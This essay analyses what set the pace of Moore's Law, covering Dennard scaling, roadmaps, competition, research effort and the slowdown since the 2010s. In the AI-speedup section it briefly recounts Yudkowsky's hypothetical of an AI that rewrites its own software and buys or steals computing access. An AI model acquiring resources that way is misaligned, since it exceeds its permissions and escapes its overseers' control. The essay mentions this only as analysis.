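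Nordhaus's series still supports Kelly on one important point, that the chip industry's plans can't have started the trend. Costs were already halving every 18 to 20 months in the twenty years before Moore's article, first on vacuum tubes and then on transistors. But rapid progress began with electronics, not in 1900, and it was not very steady afterwards. A halving took more than three times as long in the slowest decade as in the fastest.

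Graphs that cover a long period make such changes hard to see. If the cost of computation had kept falling between 1975 and 1985 as fast as in the decade before, by 1985 it would have been about a quarter of its actual level. On a logarithmic graph of Nordhaus's whole series, in which the cost falls seven-trillion-fold, a factor of four is about 5% of the height. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a forum post, adds one graphics chip to Kurzweil's plot and finds the trend essentially unbroken from 1900 to 2023, but a plot that long could also hide a slowdown. AI Impacts had found that computation per dollar was growing tenfold about every four years, but slowed to a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years over the six to eight years before 2015.

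Some people go further than Kelly and deny that the economy affects even the speed of the trend. *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), a blog post by an investor at Future Ventures, calls Moore's Law "exogenous to the economy" and the cause of economic growth. The second claim is hard to reconcile with how small the computer industry was. According to Nordhaus, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so even fast progress in them added little to the wider economy until late in the twentieth century.

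### How a steady trend could arise on its own

Kelly relies most on the mechanism behind Dennard's rule that smaller transistors are also faster and use less power. If engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage it runs on, to a fraction s of their original values, its area falls to s² of what it was. Electrons have a shorter distance to travel, so the transistor switches in a fraction s of the time. The energy of each switch is proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor stores per volt) and V is the voltage. Both shrink in proportion to s, so the energy falls to s³ of its original value.

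With s = 0.7, about twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each one is 43% faster and uses about a third of the energy each time it switches. The chip gets no hotter, because it has twice as many transistors that each use half the power. According to Kelly, Mead found the cubic gain while working on Moore's question about the limits of shrinking.

Competing chipmakers did not need a roadmap to agree on what to do next, because for several decades they could improve one feature of a chip without making another worse. Engineers in most fields have to make trade-offs. A larger aeroplane, for example, carries more people but needs more fuel.

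Physics does not determine how often manufacturers shrink components, though. Shrinking also explains only part of the early trend. In Moore's own breakdown, finer lines account for only five of the sixteen doublings from 1959 to 1975.

Many small improvements can also combine into a smooth trend. Kurzweil's appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) points out that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better way of wiring a chip and a better processor design each raise performance by some percentage, whether or not the other exists. With enough such innovations, those that help more than expected roughly offset those that help less, and the overall trend stays smooth.

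Suppose an industry tries one big project a year, with a 50% chance of doubling performance and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. On average it gets five doublings per decade, or a 32-fold gain, but in about a third of decades the gain will be less than 16-fold or more than 64-fold. If the industry instead tries 100 small projects a year, each with a 50% chance of raising performance by 0.7%, the average is the same, but about two-thirds of decades will end between 29-fold and 36-fold. Performance then doubles about every two years with very little variation, even though nobody is aiming for that rate.

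Averaging produces steady progress only while the supply of improvements lasts and only if the improvements are independent. Many changes in processor design are independent, but the parts of a new process generation depend on each other, so one late supplier holds up the rest and the delay doesn't average out. Averaging therefore explains steady progress in processor design better than it explains the timing of process generations.

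Kurzweil himself puts more weight on feedback, because engineers use computers to design better computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, computation per dollar is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about building computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computation per dollar. Together these give

dW/dt = c × W,

whose solution is exponential growth, W = W₀ × e^(ct). The result depends on exact proportionality. If knowledge grew in proportion to the square root of W, it would increase only as the square of time, which is much slower than exponential. If it grew in proportion to W², it would become infinite at a finite date, as the appendix also shows. Feedback can explain why progress speeds up, but a constant doubling time needs a coincidence or some further cause.

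Walden Rhines, the former head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, instead attributes the trend to production experience. Bits&Chips reports that he found that the cost of a switch, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, fell by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubled, a pattern known as Wright's law.

Kelly and Kurzweil both describe the last mechanism, which fits the pattern's survival through changes of hardware. A single technology typically follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and finally leveling off. In Edge's example from Kurzweil, engineers made vacuum tubes smaller until that approach stopped working. Buyers switch to new hardware once it is the better deal, so the overall trend can continue even though each technology stops improving. The periods in Nordhaus's data overlap, with vacuum tubes in use until 1961, transistors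 from 1956 and microprocessors from 1971.

However, the trend stays smooth only if a successor is ready when the old technology levels off, and nothing guarantees that one will be. If Nordhaus is right, mechanical calculators, for example, brought only modest gains for decades before electronics replaced them.

### Choosing the curve afterwards

Kelly's examples can't show that exponential improvement is inevitable, because he chose them for having improved exponentially. He writes in The Technium that he gathered as many cases of exponential progress as he could find, and that most technical progress is not exponential. The fuel economy of cars, the top speed of electric motors and the hardness of steel did not improve exponentially. Even in chipmaking, some trends did not continue. In 1975 Moore extrapolated the diameter of wafers to show how ridiculous such exercises can be, and got nearly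 two metres for the year 2000. The industry reached 30 centimetres.

Kelly also allows the measure to change. Camera makers doubled the number of pixels until customers had enough of them and began to care about pictures in low light, which started a new curve. He expects the same to happen with chips, and says that Moore's Law, "redefined", will never end. But if people can pick a new measure whenever the old one slows, no slowdown could count against the claim.

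Kelly's opening example has this weakness. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed records of aircraft since the Wright brothers, and the curve implied that a vehicle could reach orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, so Kelly counts the curve as right. But it was right only for someone who switched from aeroplanes to rockets at the right time. As Kelly himself says, aeroplanes did not keep getting faster at an exponential rate. An Air Force planner who used the curve to order aircraft would have been badly wrong.

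## The view that Moore's Law ran at the fastest possible pace

Someone who says Moore's Law ran at the fastest possible pace may mean that chipmakers could not have added components any faster with the money and engineers they had, or that no amount of money and engineers would have helped. The strongest claim is that no technology of any kind can improve faster than chips did.

Only the modest version, about the resources that companies actually had, has much support in print, and most of that is remarks rather than a worked-out argument. Nobody seems to have published a clear defence of the other two. When Kelly calls the trend inevitable, he means only its direction, and some technologies on his list of doubling times in The Technium improved faster than processors.

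### The best case for a limit

Moore's choice of data makes his trend look like a limit. His 1975 graph has four points from the early 1960s, a cluster from the early 1970s, and nothing for 1965 to 1968. In 1979 he explained that he had struggled to find products from those years whose complexity came "close to the potential limit". He wanted to show the most complex chips that companies could make commercially, so he left out chips that fell well short. His line therefore shows how quickly the maximum complexity rose, or what Moore took to be the maximum, rather than how quickly ordinary products improved.

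Competition gave companies a reason to extend this limit. A company that could fit more components on a chip could undercut its rivals. Mack, in IEEE Spectrum, credits the law's long run to free-market incentives, hard work and ingenuity. If an affordable way to go much faster had existed, some company should have found it and taken the market.

Several companies tried to take a bigger step around 1980, when the industry was moving from DRAM chips with about 16,000 bits to chips with about 64,000. Most American manufacturers wanted a head start on the generation after that, so they used new designs and manufacturing methods for the 64,000-bit chip. Nearly all of them ran into unexpected problems. Japanese companies improved their 16,000-bit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips quickly, at enormous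 cost. This is probably the best historical evidence that going faster was hard, because experienced companies tried it and ended up slower.

Mark Kryder's account of product cycles could then explain why the fastest possible doubling took close to two years. If engineers can usually double performance in one cycle but rarely increase it fivefold, one-year cycles would produce the yearly doubling Moore projected in 1965, and two-year cycles would produce the two-year doubling he projected in 1975.

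### What the best chips can't show

Moore had in mind a limit on what factories could make in a given year. In 1970 nobody could profitably put a million components on a chip, because almost every chip would have had a defect. We can't infer from this whether engineers with larger budgets could have built the factories of 1975 by 1973. The best chip of each year shows what companies achieved, but not how quickly chips would have improved with ten times as many people working on them.

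The missing years also weaken the argument. Between 1965 and 1968, factories improved faster than designers could find uses for the extra components, so companies sold simpler chips than they could have made. The industry was therefore below its limit, and a graph that included those chips would look less regular. Moore's choice of chips may also have been partly circular. If he used his line to judge how close a chip came to the limit, leaving out the chips far below the line guaranteed that the rest would fit.

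Kryder's explanation has a different weakness. He gives a plausible reason why companies settle for doubling, but not a reason why they couldn't do more. He said that almost any engineer can deliver a factor of two, so a factor of two is not a maximum. There are also many possible goals between a factor of two and a factor of five. A company that managed a factor of three every two years would be doubling every 15 months, and after ten years its products would be 243 times better instead of 32 times.

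Kryder also did not think that the pace was fixed. He told Kelly that disk makers could probably double the growth rate of density for less than double the research budget. Kelly puts that growth rate at 40% a year, which doubles density every 25 months. At 80% a year, density would double every 14 months. Kryder was guessing, and only about disks, but he ran the technical side of a company that made them. If more research money would have had even a roughly similar effect on chips, the claim that no amount of resources could have sped up their progress is false.

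Rival chipmakers also probably did not want to go as fast as they could. Moore pointed out that a company far ahead of the others must pay for new equipment by itself. Noam, in *Moore’s Law at risk from industry of delay*, a column for the Financial Times, adds that such a company may design products too advanced to find buyers. A company that falls behind has to add engineers, money and partners. If these help it catch up, a company on schedule could presumably use them to get ahead, but it doesn't because it has little to gain.

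Andrew Odlyzko of Bell Laboratories, whom Kelly quotes in The Technium, said that managers told a researcher and 999 colleagues to double the performance of the company's processors in the next 18 months, to keep up with competitors, or be fired. He contrasted this with giving a researcher tools and asking for something that would leapfrog the competition. People will work very hard under that pressure, but they have no reason to try something that might triple performance if it might also make them late.

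The American memory makers of 1980 remain a good example for the view that the industry could not have moved faster. They could not take the larger step with the budgets they had, and trying to do so delayed them. But the Japanese companies that beat them had just completed a joint research programme that ran from 1976 to 1979. Their government paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. These companies had started several years behind, so the extra resources clearly sped them up. It is unknown whether even more money would have put them ahead of the industry's schedule, because they used the programme to catch up and then released the new chip at about the expected time.

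### Whether competition made processors improve faster

The argument that Moore's Law ran at the fastest possible pace assumes that competition drives companies towards that pace. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) examined whether competition had this effect on Intel and its smaller rival AMD, which together sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. The paper used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, sales, production costs, research spending and the speed of processors on standard tests. Speed is not the same as the number of components, but it is what customers were paying for.

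The speed of the best processors doubled about every 21 months, but unevenly. In nearly a fifth of quarters it jumped by more than 20%, and in more than a fifth it did not rise at all.

In Goettler and Gordon's model, each company decides every quarter what price to charge and how much to spend on research. Spending more raises the chance that the quality of the company's best processor rises by one step, or about 20%. A company that is behind advances more easily, because it can learn from the leader. Buyers already own a processor that does not wear out, and they choose between replacing it now and waiting for a better or cheaper one. Goettler and Gordon set the model's parameters so that its average prices, sales and rates of improvement matched the real ones, then calculated what would happen if the market were different.

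| Market in the model | Steps in quality per quarter | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $1,672 million |
| A planner who maximises the combined benefit to buyers and companies | 0.869 | $6,672 million |

Without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2% faster. Old processors keep working and compete with new ones, so Intel has to offer something clearly better to make its customers buy again. Without a rival, it can also charge more for the improvement, which makes research more profitable. If Intel instead faced an exact copy of itself, the rate of improvement would drop to 0.501, because a price war would remove much of that profit.

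These results depend on the market. Progress in the model would be faster under competition if there were enough first-time buyers, or if customers cared much more about quality and much less about price. So having rivals is not by itself evidence that chipmakers were close to the maximum pace.

The planner's rate is more relevant to whether Moore's Law ran at the fastest possible pace. It is 45% higher than the rate when Intel and AMD compete, so speed would have doubled in a little under five quarters instead of seven. Companies choose a slower rate because they pay for the research but receive only a small part of the benefit. In the model, buyers receive 88% of the combined benefit under that competition. If this is even roughly right, companies maximising their profits would have improved their processors more slowly than they could have.

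But the planner also spends eight times as much. The result contradicts the claim that no amount of resources would have helped, but not the modest claim that companies did the best they could with what they spent. It also suggests that the extra money would have bought much less progress per dollar. Kryder, by contrast, expected to double the growth rate of disks for less than double the money.

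The figure of 0.869 is not a very reliable estimate of the real maximum. Neither company spent close to $6.7 billion a quarter on research in those years, so the result depends on what Goettler and Gordon assumed about the link between spending and success. The model also builds in a maximum by limiting each company to one step per quarter, although real processors sometimes gained more than that.

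### Whether companies left a faster method unused

If chipmakers knew of a faster way to work and did not use it, their pace was not the fastest possible. Participants in an online discussion argued over one possible example, the computer simulations that engineers run before making a chip to predict how its transistors will behave and to check its logic. One participant thought that simulation helped to set the pace of Moore's Law, because a computer from 1980 would have needed months or years to simulate a processor from 2012. Engineers cannot skip ahead because they need each generation of computers to design the next.

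Another participant replied that in this case the trend should have broken when processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially. If the steps of a simulation must run one after another, only a faster processor can shorten it. Moore's Law continued, so engineers must have been able to divide the simulations among many processors. But then Intel could have bought more computers twenty years earlier and got ahead of the trend.

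The first participant answered that dividing up the simulations had been unnecessary because single processors were still getting faster. The critic took this as a concession, because a company that wanted to go as fast as possible, rather than just stay on schedule, would have divided them up anyway.

The defence against this was that software running on many computers at once is complicated and expensive, and a company that waited a year or two could buy machines twice as fast. The benefit of faster simulations is also limited. If engineers spend 30% of their time waiting for simulations, making every simulation instant would let them finish their work only 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 times as fast. If all the work on a new generation sped up by this factor, a two-year cycle would shrink to 17 months.

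Either way, companies were not going as fast as was technically possible. Whether the shared target held them back depends on what else they could have done with the money. If more computers would have brought a bigger gain than whatever Intel bought instead, Intel could have gone faster on the same budget, and satisfaction with the schedule is a likely reason it didn't. If not, Intel was doing the best it could afford. Neither participant had figures for what Intel spent on simulation.

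### Whether faster engineers would raise the pace

The speed of the engineers could change, as well as the amount of money. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers what would happen if AI systems took over research and used the results to improve themselves. He argues that people extrapolated Moore's Law from a world in which humans did the engineering, so if the engineers become faster, chips should improve faster than the extrapolation. In the extreme case where thinking is the only part of the work that takes time, engineers who think ten times as fast would cut the doubling time from 24 months to 2.4.

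Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released with a delay. If the immediately released neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could control the reaction because he understood this. Someone who saw only the smooth curve of neutron counts would not have known how small an increase in the factor would make the number grow far faster.

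Yudkowsky adds that he does not mean this as an analogy for AI. But it illustrates a general problem with extrapolation, that a steady trend may depend on a condition nobody has varied. For Moore's Law, the speed of human thought could be such a condition.

Tim Tyler, in an online reply to Yudkowsky, objected that although the brains of the engineers behind Moore's Law stayed about the same, their computers, software and shared knowledge kept improving. He thinks this is the only reason the pace held up. If someone took away Intel's tools, he wrote, its progress would stop immediately. Another participant replied that engineers have always used better computers to build better computers, so this effect is already part of the trend and gives no reason to expect progress faster than the trend.

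Tyler is right about the tools, but his conclusion does not follow without a further assumption. If the tools kept improving and the doubling time did not shrink, something must have offset them. The obvious candidate is that the work got harder. Suppose that each doubling of the number of components makes the next doubling twice as hard, and that the pace is proportional to

(speed of thought × quality of tools) / difficulty.

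If the tools are computers that use the same chips, their quality might also double each time. The better tools would then offset the added difficulty, and the pace of progress would depend only on how fast engineers think. Engineers who thought ten times as fast would improve chips ten times as fast, for as long as both patterns lasted. Tyler's point about tools would then lead to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

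The result is different if progress depended mainly on companies hiring more engineers and spending more money. Suppose this effort doubled every two years regardless of how fast chips were improving. Engineers who suddenly became ten times as fast would again speed up progress tenfold at first, but the difficulty would rise faster than the effort. After about 3.3 extra doublings, the work would be ten times as hard relative to the effort. Chips would then be back to one doubling every two years, ten times ahead of the old trend line.

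Yudkowsky also lists a more pessimistic possibility, in which the easy discoveries run out so quickly that millions of brilliant AI scientists achieve only slightly more than one would. The history of Moore's Law is not enough to tell which of these cases is right, because tools, spending and difficulty all rose together. Human engineers with ordinary brains kept up the pace for decades, but nobody has seen what happens when engineers think faster.

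One participant in the discussion proposed a test of whether people or experiments limit a laboratory's pace. If the laboratory is open only from nine to five, people are the limit, and researchers who did not have to eat or sleep could get at least three times as much done. If the researchers sit idle until results come in, the experiments are the limit.

Several people replied that their laboratories ran all night. One had spent about three months designing and building an experiment and then almost a year collecting data around the clock. Infinitely fast thinking would have saved at most three months out of fifteen, making the project 1.25 times as fast. Tyler did not like the test, because computers are so fast that they will sit idle most of the time while people work, even if they contribute a great deal. The replies were also anecdotes from other fields, and chip factories may be different.

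### What AI could speed up in chipmaking

The same calculation can be applied to a new generation of chips. As an invented example, suppose that a generation takes 24 months, of which people need 12 to think and make decisions, computers need 4 for simulations, and the factory needs 8 to make and test wafers. If AI systems do the thinking k times as fast as people, the generation takes

12/k + 4 + 8 months.

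With k = 10 this is 13.2 months, and no value of k brings it below 12. Extremely fast thinking would therefore only double the pace, unless it also reduced the amount of simulation or the number of test wafers. It might well do so, since a better engineer needs fewer attempts, but each wafer still needed would take as long as before.

Yudkowsky allows for this kind of delay. In his scenario of explosive progress, an AI system starts by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing access to existing computers, because it can do both without waiting for a new chip factory. His more dramatic conclusions therefore do not require Moore's Law to speed up first.

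How much AI already helps chip designers is hard to measure, because they have relied on automatic tools for decades. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming Google AI chip by removing some unnecessary bits. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But Google DeepMind also reported that the usual design software had independently found the same improvement at a later stage. This is a small example of what Tyler described, a new tool doing work that older tools already did.

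The AlphaEvolve example also concerns the design of a circuit, not the number of components that fit on a chip. Better design can raise performance without a change in manufacturing. To speed up Moore's Law in the strict sense, AI would have to help engineers develop new manufacturing processes sooner. Those processes depend on experiments with real wafers and on suppliers who need years to build their machines.

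## Whether planning changed the pace

The pace of Moore's Law has changed several times, and each change can help test whether planners set the pace. If they did, they should have chosen a new target first, and chips should then have improved at that rate. If planners only wrote down a rate chipmakers had already reached, or if chipmakers missed the target, then competition, research spending or physics probably mattered more than planning.

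### Intel's target of 1983

In 1983, Intel responded to competition from Japanese memory makers by adopting a target of four times as many components every three years, or a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, the number of components would grow about 100-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold at Moore's 1975 rate of doubling every two years.

But memory makers had kept up this pace for roughly ten years before Intel adopted it, so Intel's target can't have caused it. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* dates the 18-month doubling to about 1972, and lists memory chips with about 1,000 bits in 1972, 4,000 in 1975 and 16,000 in 1978. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) likewise reports that memory chips quadrupled every three years from the mid-1970s, each time with a new process generation.

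If the target sped up Intel's own processors, the effect was small. The 8086 of June 1978 had about 29,000 transistors, the 80386 of October 1985 had 275,000, and the Pentium of March 1993 had 3.1 million. The number doubled about every 27 months between the 8086 and the 80386, and about every 26 months between the 80386 and the Pentium. If it had quadrupled every three years from 1985, the Pentium would have had about 8.5 million transistors. However, three chips are a small sample, and a processor is harder to design than a memory chip, which repeats the same cell.

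Intel had also fallen behind in manufacturing. Until it left the DRAM business in 1985, it had developed its newest processes for memory chips. Flamm compares when Intel and the DRAM makers began using each process, and finds that Intel was two years behind in 1989 and three years behind in 1991, and caught up only in 1997. For more than a decade after 1983, Moore's Law did not keep Intel's factories at the leading edge, although *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* describes it as a tool for outcompeting other chipmakers.

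The DRAM makers could stay there because they sold more chips of a single standard type than anyone else, so they had the most to gain from new equipment. Intel changed its target because of competition, and sales volume probably determined which companies could meet it.

### Shorter generations in the 1990s

The 1994 edition of the American roadmap scheduled a new process generation every three years. Processor makers kept to this schedule at first, then went faster. The table compares the roadmap with the dates Kyu gives for leading processors.

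| Smallest feature in the roadmap (micrometres) | Planned year | Processors reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 | 2007 | May 2004 (0.09) |
| 0.07 | 2010 | January 2006 (0.065) |

By 2006 processors were about four years ahead of the plan, though the comparison isn't exact because the planned years are for memory chips. The planners had noticed the change, and the 1997 edition of the plan moved from three-year to two-year generations.

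If each generation doubles transistor density, shortening the time between generations from three years to two raises yearly growth in density from 26% to 41%. After ten years, density is 32 times its starting level instead of ten times. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, transistors become 29% cheaper each year instead of 21%.

Flamm gives planning much of the credit. SEMATECH, the American research consortium, sponsored the roadmaps to speed up the introduction of new processes. He concludes that coordinating so many technologies "apparently succeeded in raising the tempo" for over a decade. Flamm worked as a consultant at SEMATECH in the 2000s, which gives him inside knowledge of the industry but also some reason to think well of SEMATECH.

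The dates in the 1994 roadmap can't have caused the acceleration, because companies that followed them would have gone more slowly. Planning could still have helped, because once the working groups found a gap, suppliers could fill it sooner than the schedule required. The roadmap may also have given each company a date to beat.

Whether the roadmap had time to do this depends on when the acceleration began. The industry's roadmaps originally dated the acceleration to 1995, but editions after 2004 moved it to 1998. The later date fits the planning view, because by then the roadmaps had existed for about six years and the two-year interval was already in print. But a machine that a factory used in 1995 had probably been in development before the first roadmap appeared in 1992. Flamm finds a date in the mid-1990s more convincing, which weakens his case for the roadmap.

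*A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2013) attributes the acceleration to the companies that make chipmaking equipment, such as Nikon, Canon, ASML and Applied Materials. In this model, a processor maker does best to replace its equipment once that equipment has fallen a certain distance behind the best available. If suppliers improve their machines faster, the equipment reaches that point sooner and the chipmaker upgrades more often. Intel adopted 14 generations of equipment between 1971 and 2008. Each generation shrank transistors by roughly the same factor, but Intel adopted new generations more often after 1990.

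This fits the data well, but it doesn't explain why the suppliers sped up. SEMATECH may be part of the reason, because it had been paying to improve American equipment since 1987. If so, public and industry money mattered more than the schedule. But Nikon and Canon are Japanese, so American funding can't be the whole explanation.

Intel's own acceleration also has a simpler cause, which is that Intel was behind the memory makers and could buy machines that already existed. It began to adopt a new process every two years while the rest of the industry still took three. Catching up can explain Intel's pace until 1997, but not why it then kept up a two-year cycle at the leading edge until 2014.

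On balance, the 1990s are the best evidence that coordination raised the pace. They give little support to the narrower view that chipmakers kept to a certain pace because a forecast had predicted it. They also count against the idea of a natural rate, since the same basic technology improved much faster after the mid-1990s than before.

### What chip prices add

Economists often study prices instead of transistor counts, because prices reflect improvements that a count leaves out. But a price can fall either because a product has become cheaper to make or because the seller accepts a smaller profit, so Pillai uses processor speed.

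Processor prices after 2001 wrongly suggest that chip technology slowed down sharply. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 and by about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. But new process generations still arrived every two years, and the cost of making a transistor on Intel's leading processors fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. Much of the change in prices came from Intel's profit margin, which recovered after the technology slump of 2001.

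Processor speeds did grow more slowly in those years. In Flamm's analysis of standard tests, Intel's desktop processors became 58% faster each year between 1995 and 2000 at tasks such as compressing video or searching gene sequences. The annual gain fell to 33% until 2004 and 17% from 2005 onwards. Pillai finds that equipment suppliers did not cause the slowdown, because they kept delivering machines that made smaller transistors. Designers were getting less speed out of each additional transistor. Once Dennard's rule no longer held, a higher clock rate (the number of steps a processor takes per second) made chips too hot, and several processors on one chip help only if software can divide its work between them.

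In this case, the industry met its schedule for shrinking transistors, but customers still got less improvement than before. Physics explains the slowdown better than planning does, because no roadmap could change how much heat a chip gives off at a higher clock rate.

Economists disagree even about what happened to prices after 2005. The official US index showed processor prices falling by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011, and only 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the index became inaccurate when Intel changed how it set prices.

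The index follows the price of the same model over time. Intel might introduce a processor that is twice as fast as its $300 model for the same price. If it then cuts the old model to $150, the index records a fall of 50%. If it leaves the old model at $300, the index records no change, although customers still get twice the speed for their money. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, Intel moved towards leaving old models' prices unchanged after 2006. Byrne and his co-authors built an index from measured performance instead, and it showed prices still falling rapidly.

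Flamm thinks such findings are most likely a statistical mistake. An average performance score leaves out features such as the number of processors on the chip and the size of its built-in memory, which affect what the chip costs to make. He also points to other products, such as South Korean DRAM chips, whose export price fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2% a year until 2016.

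Memory prices are weaker evidence than they seem, because by 2011 three companies sold between 80% and 90% of all DRAM, and companies with few rivals have less reason to cut prices. Flamm is probably right that something slowed down, since manufacturing costs also suggest a slowdown. But the price studies can't show whether planning affected the number of components, which may keep doubling whatever customers pay.

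### The slowdown since the 2010s

Intel had a strong incentive to keep to its two-year cycle, which it named "tick-tock" in 2007 and built its marketing around. One year it would introduce a new manufacturing process, and the next year a new processor design. Intel kept to this schedule until the 14-nanometre process of 2014. The next process, 10-nanometre, reached volume production only in 2019, about four years later than Intel first planned. Intel acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its annual report for 2016.

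Here the expectation of a doubling every two years was not self-fulfilling, even though Intel, its biggest promoter, believed in it and had the money to pursue it. Transistor density rose 2.7-fold over five years, which is equivalent to a doubling every three and a half years. Ambition may even have made the delay worse, because Intel tried to achieve that whole increase in one generation. American memory makers had similarly tried to take too large a step in 1980.

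But Intel was also partly responsible for its delay. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, and Samsung of South Korea moved ahead while Intel struggled. If a fixed physical limit had caused the whole delay, all three companies should have been equally late. Intel's customers could also turn to these competitors.

The industry as a whole slowed down too. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, put the doubling time of transistor density at more than three years. That means growth of less than 26% a year, below even the rate that shrinking alone delivered before the acceleration of the 1990s. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025, fits about 15% more transistors into a typical chip than its predecessor, according to the company. Over the two years or so between these processes, that is around 7% a year. (Names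 like "2-nanometre" no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.)

The number of components can grow faster than their density if manufacturers use more silicon. Nvidia's leading AI processor had 54 billion transistors in 2020 and 208 billion in 2024, which is close to a doubling every two years. But the 2024 processor consists of two joined pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each, so the number per piece took about four years to double. Whether Moore's Law still holds therefore depends on whether two joined pieces count as one chip.

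Rising processing costs had become a problem before the delays. Flamm reproduces figures that Intel published for its processes from 2002 to 2014. Over that period, the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose 2.5-fold, while the area of a transistor shrank to about 4% of its initial size. Transistors still became 14% to 22% cheaper each year, but they would have become 29% cheaper each year if processing costs had stayed constant and transistor area had halved every two years.

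Flamm noticed that the area per transistor in these figures shrank by the same 38% in five successive generations. He suspects that Intel calculated the numbers from its long-run trend rather than averaging what its factories had made. If so, some of the apparent evidence that the trend continued was calculated by assuming that it had.

Intel's customers and competitors benefited less. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay others to make them, complained that transistors had stopped getting much cheaper with the generation introduced around 2012. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. A marketing director at Samsung said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres. The cost of designing an advanced chip had also risen, from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014, so only products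 sold in very large numbers could justify the newest process.

In the past, larger wafers held down processing costs, because a factory can process a larger wafer in almost the same number of steps. In 2005 Intel's head of manufacturing technology expected 450-millimetre wafers to arrive with the 22-nanometre process. Intel introduced that process in 2012 on 300-millimetre wafers, and by 2020 no chipmaker had moved to the larger size. Intel's public expectation was not enough to bring about the change. Every equipment maker would have had to redesign its machines, and few companies remained to buy them.

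Coordination was also breaking down, which could support the planning view. Flamm reports that Intel and others left the international roadmap around 2012, and by 2016 it had ended. But the cost problems appeared in processes that companies had developed while the roadmap was still running, so it seems more likely that companies abandoned the common schedule because it had become so expensive to meet. The end of the roadmap may then have made matters worse, but there are too few cases to separate the two effects.

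### How much effort each doubling took

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, measures the amount of chip research by dividing spending on it by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have employed. By 2014 this number was about 18 times as high as in 1971. Density had meanwhile grown at a roughly constant 35% a year, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the yearly growth as in 1971.

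An 18-fold increase in the number of researchers over 43 years is about 7% a year. The same number of people could not have kept the trend going. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and everything else in this calculation had been the same, density growth would have fallen far below 35% a year.

A shared target, as the planning view proposes, would explain why companies increased their spending just enough to keep the pace roughly constant as research became harder. A company that must double the density of its chips in two years hires as many engineers as it thinks the job requires. If the job has become harder by the next doubling, it hires more, so its budget changes while the pace stays the same.

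Another explanation is that research budgets grew because chip sales did. Sales grew enormously, and companies that spend a set share of their sales on research spend more as they grow. The pace would then depend on what that budget could buy, and its steadiness would be partly luck. Bloom's data don't show whether companies raised spending to meet a target or because their sales had grown. The interval between generations went from three years to two, and then to nearly five at Intel, so effort never matched difficulty very exactly.

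### Imagining a different history

Nobody can rerun the history of chips without Moore's article, but people have tried to work out how much would have to change for the trend to disappear. One informal test, from an online essay about forecasting, is to try to imagine the events behind a forecast changing without affecting the outcome, or the outcome changing even though those events stayed the same. If either is easy to imagine, the forecast was not based on what mattered.

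For example, someone might claim that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Luther's theses of 1517. But we can easily imagine a similar reformer in 1217 whom the Church burned and everyone forgot. Counting from that reformer would put Western dominance in 1617 instead of 1917, even though the rest of history might have gone much the same.

The essay does the same with Moore's Law, imagining that Intel went bankrupt early, that silicon was hard to get, or that nobody thought of some important use for computers. None of these changes would clearly have ended the trend, so the essay concludes that it was resilient, but says we don't really know what causes it.

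That admission weakens the test, because if we don't know the cause of the trend, we may not know where to look for an event that would break it. One of his examples was a world where nobody discovered photolithography, the method of printing chips with light, and he did not think this would clearly stop Moore's Law either. But Flamm calls photolithography the technology that set the pace, and without it chipmakers would have needed some other cheap way to make millions of tiny components at once. A reader also objected that he had tested Moore's Law too leniently. An asteroid that killed half of humanity in 1985 would have ended it, and he had allowed asteroids when he tested other forecasts.

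Imagining the industry without Intel is a better test of the trend's direction than of its pace. Other companies would probably still have made smaller transistors, since these were cheaper, but they might not have doubled the number on a chip every two years. We can study the pace from what actually happened, because ordinary changes in equipment, competition and costs have altered it several times.

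In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the writer Gwern doubts that even the direction of progress was secure. Gwern's essay is about whether governments could delay the computer emulation of human brains by regulating chip factories. Moore's Law lasted for over 60 years and sometimes sped up, which suggests that it would be hard to stop, but this record tells us little about how it would fare in worse conditions. During that time nobody seriously tried to stop it, there were no major wars in the United States, Japan or Taiwan, and the American government subsidised chip research during the Cold War to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

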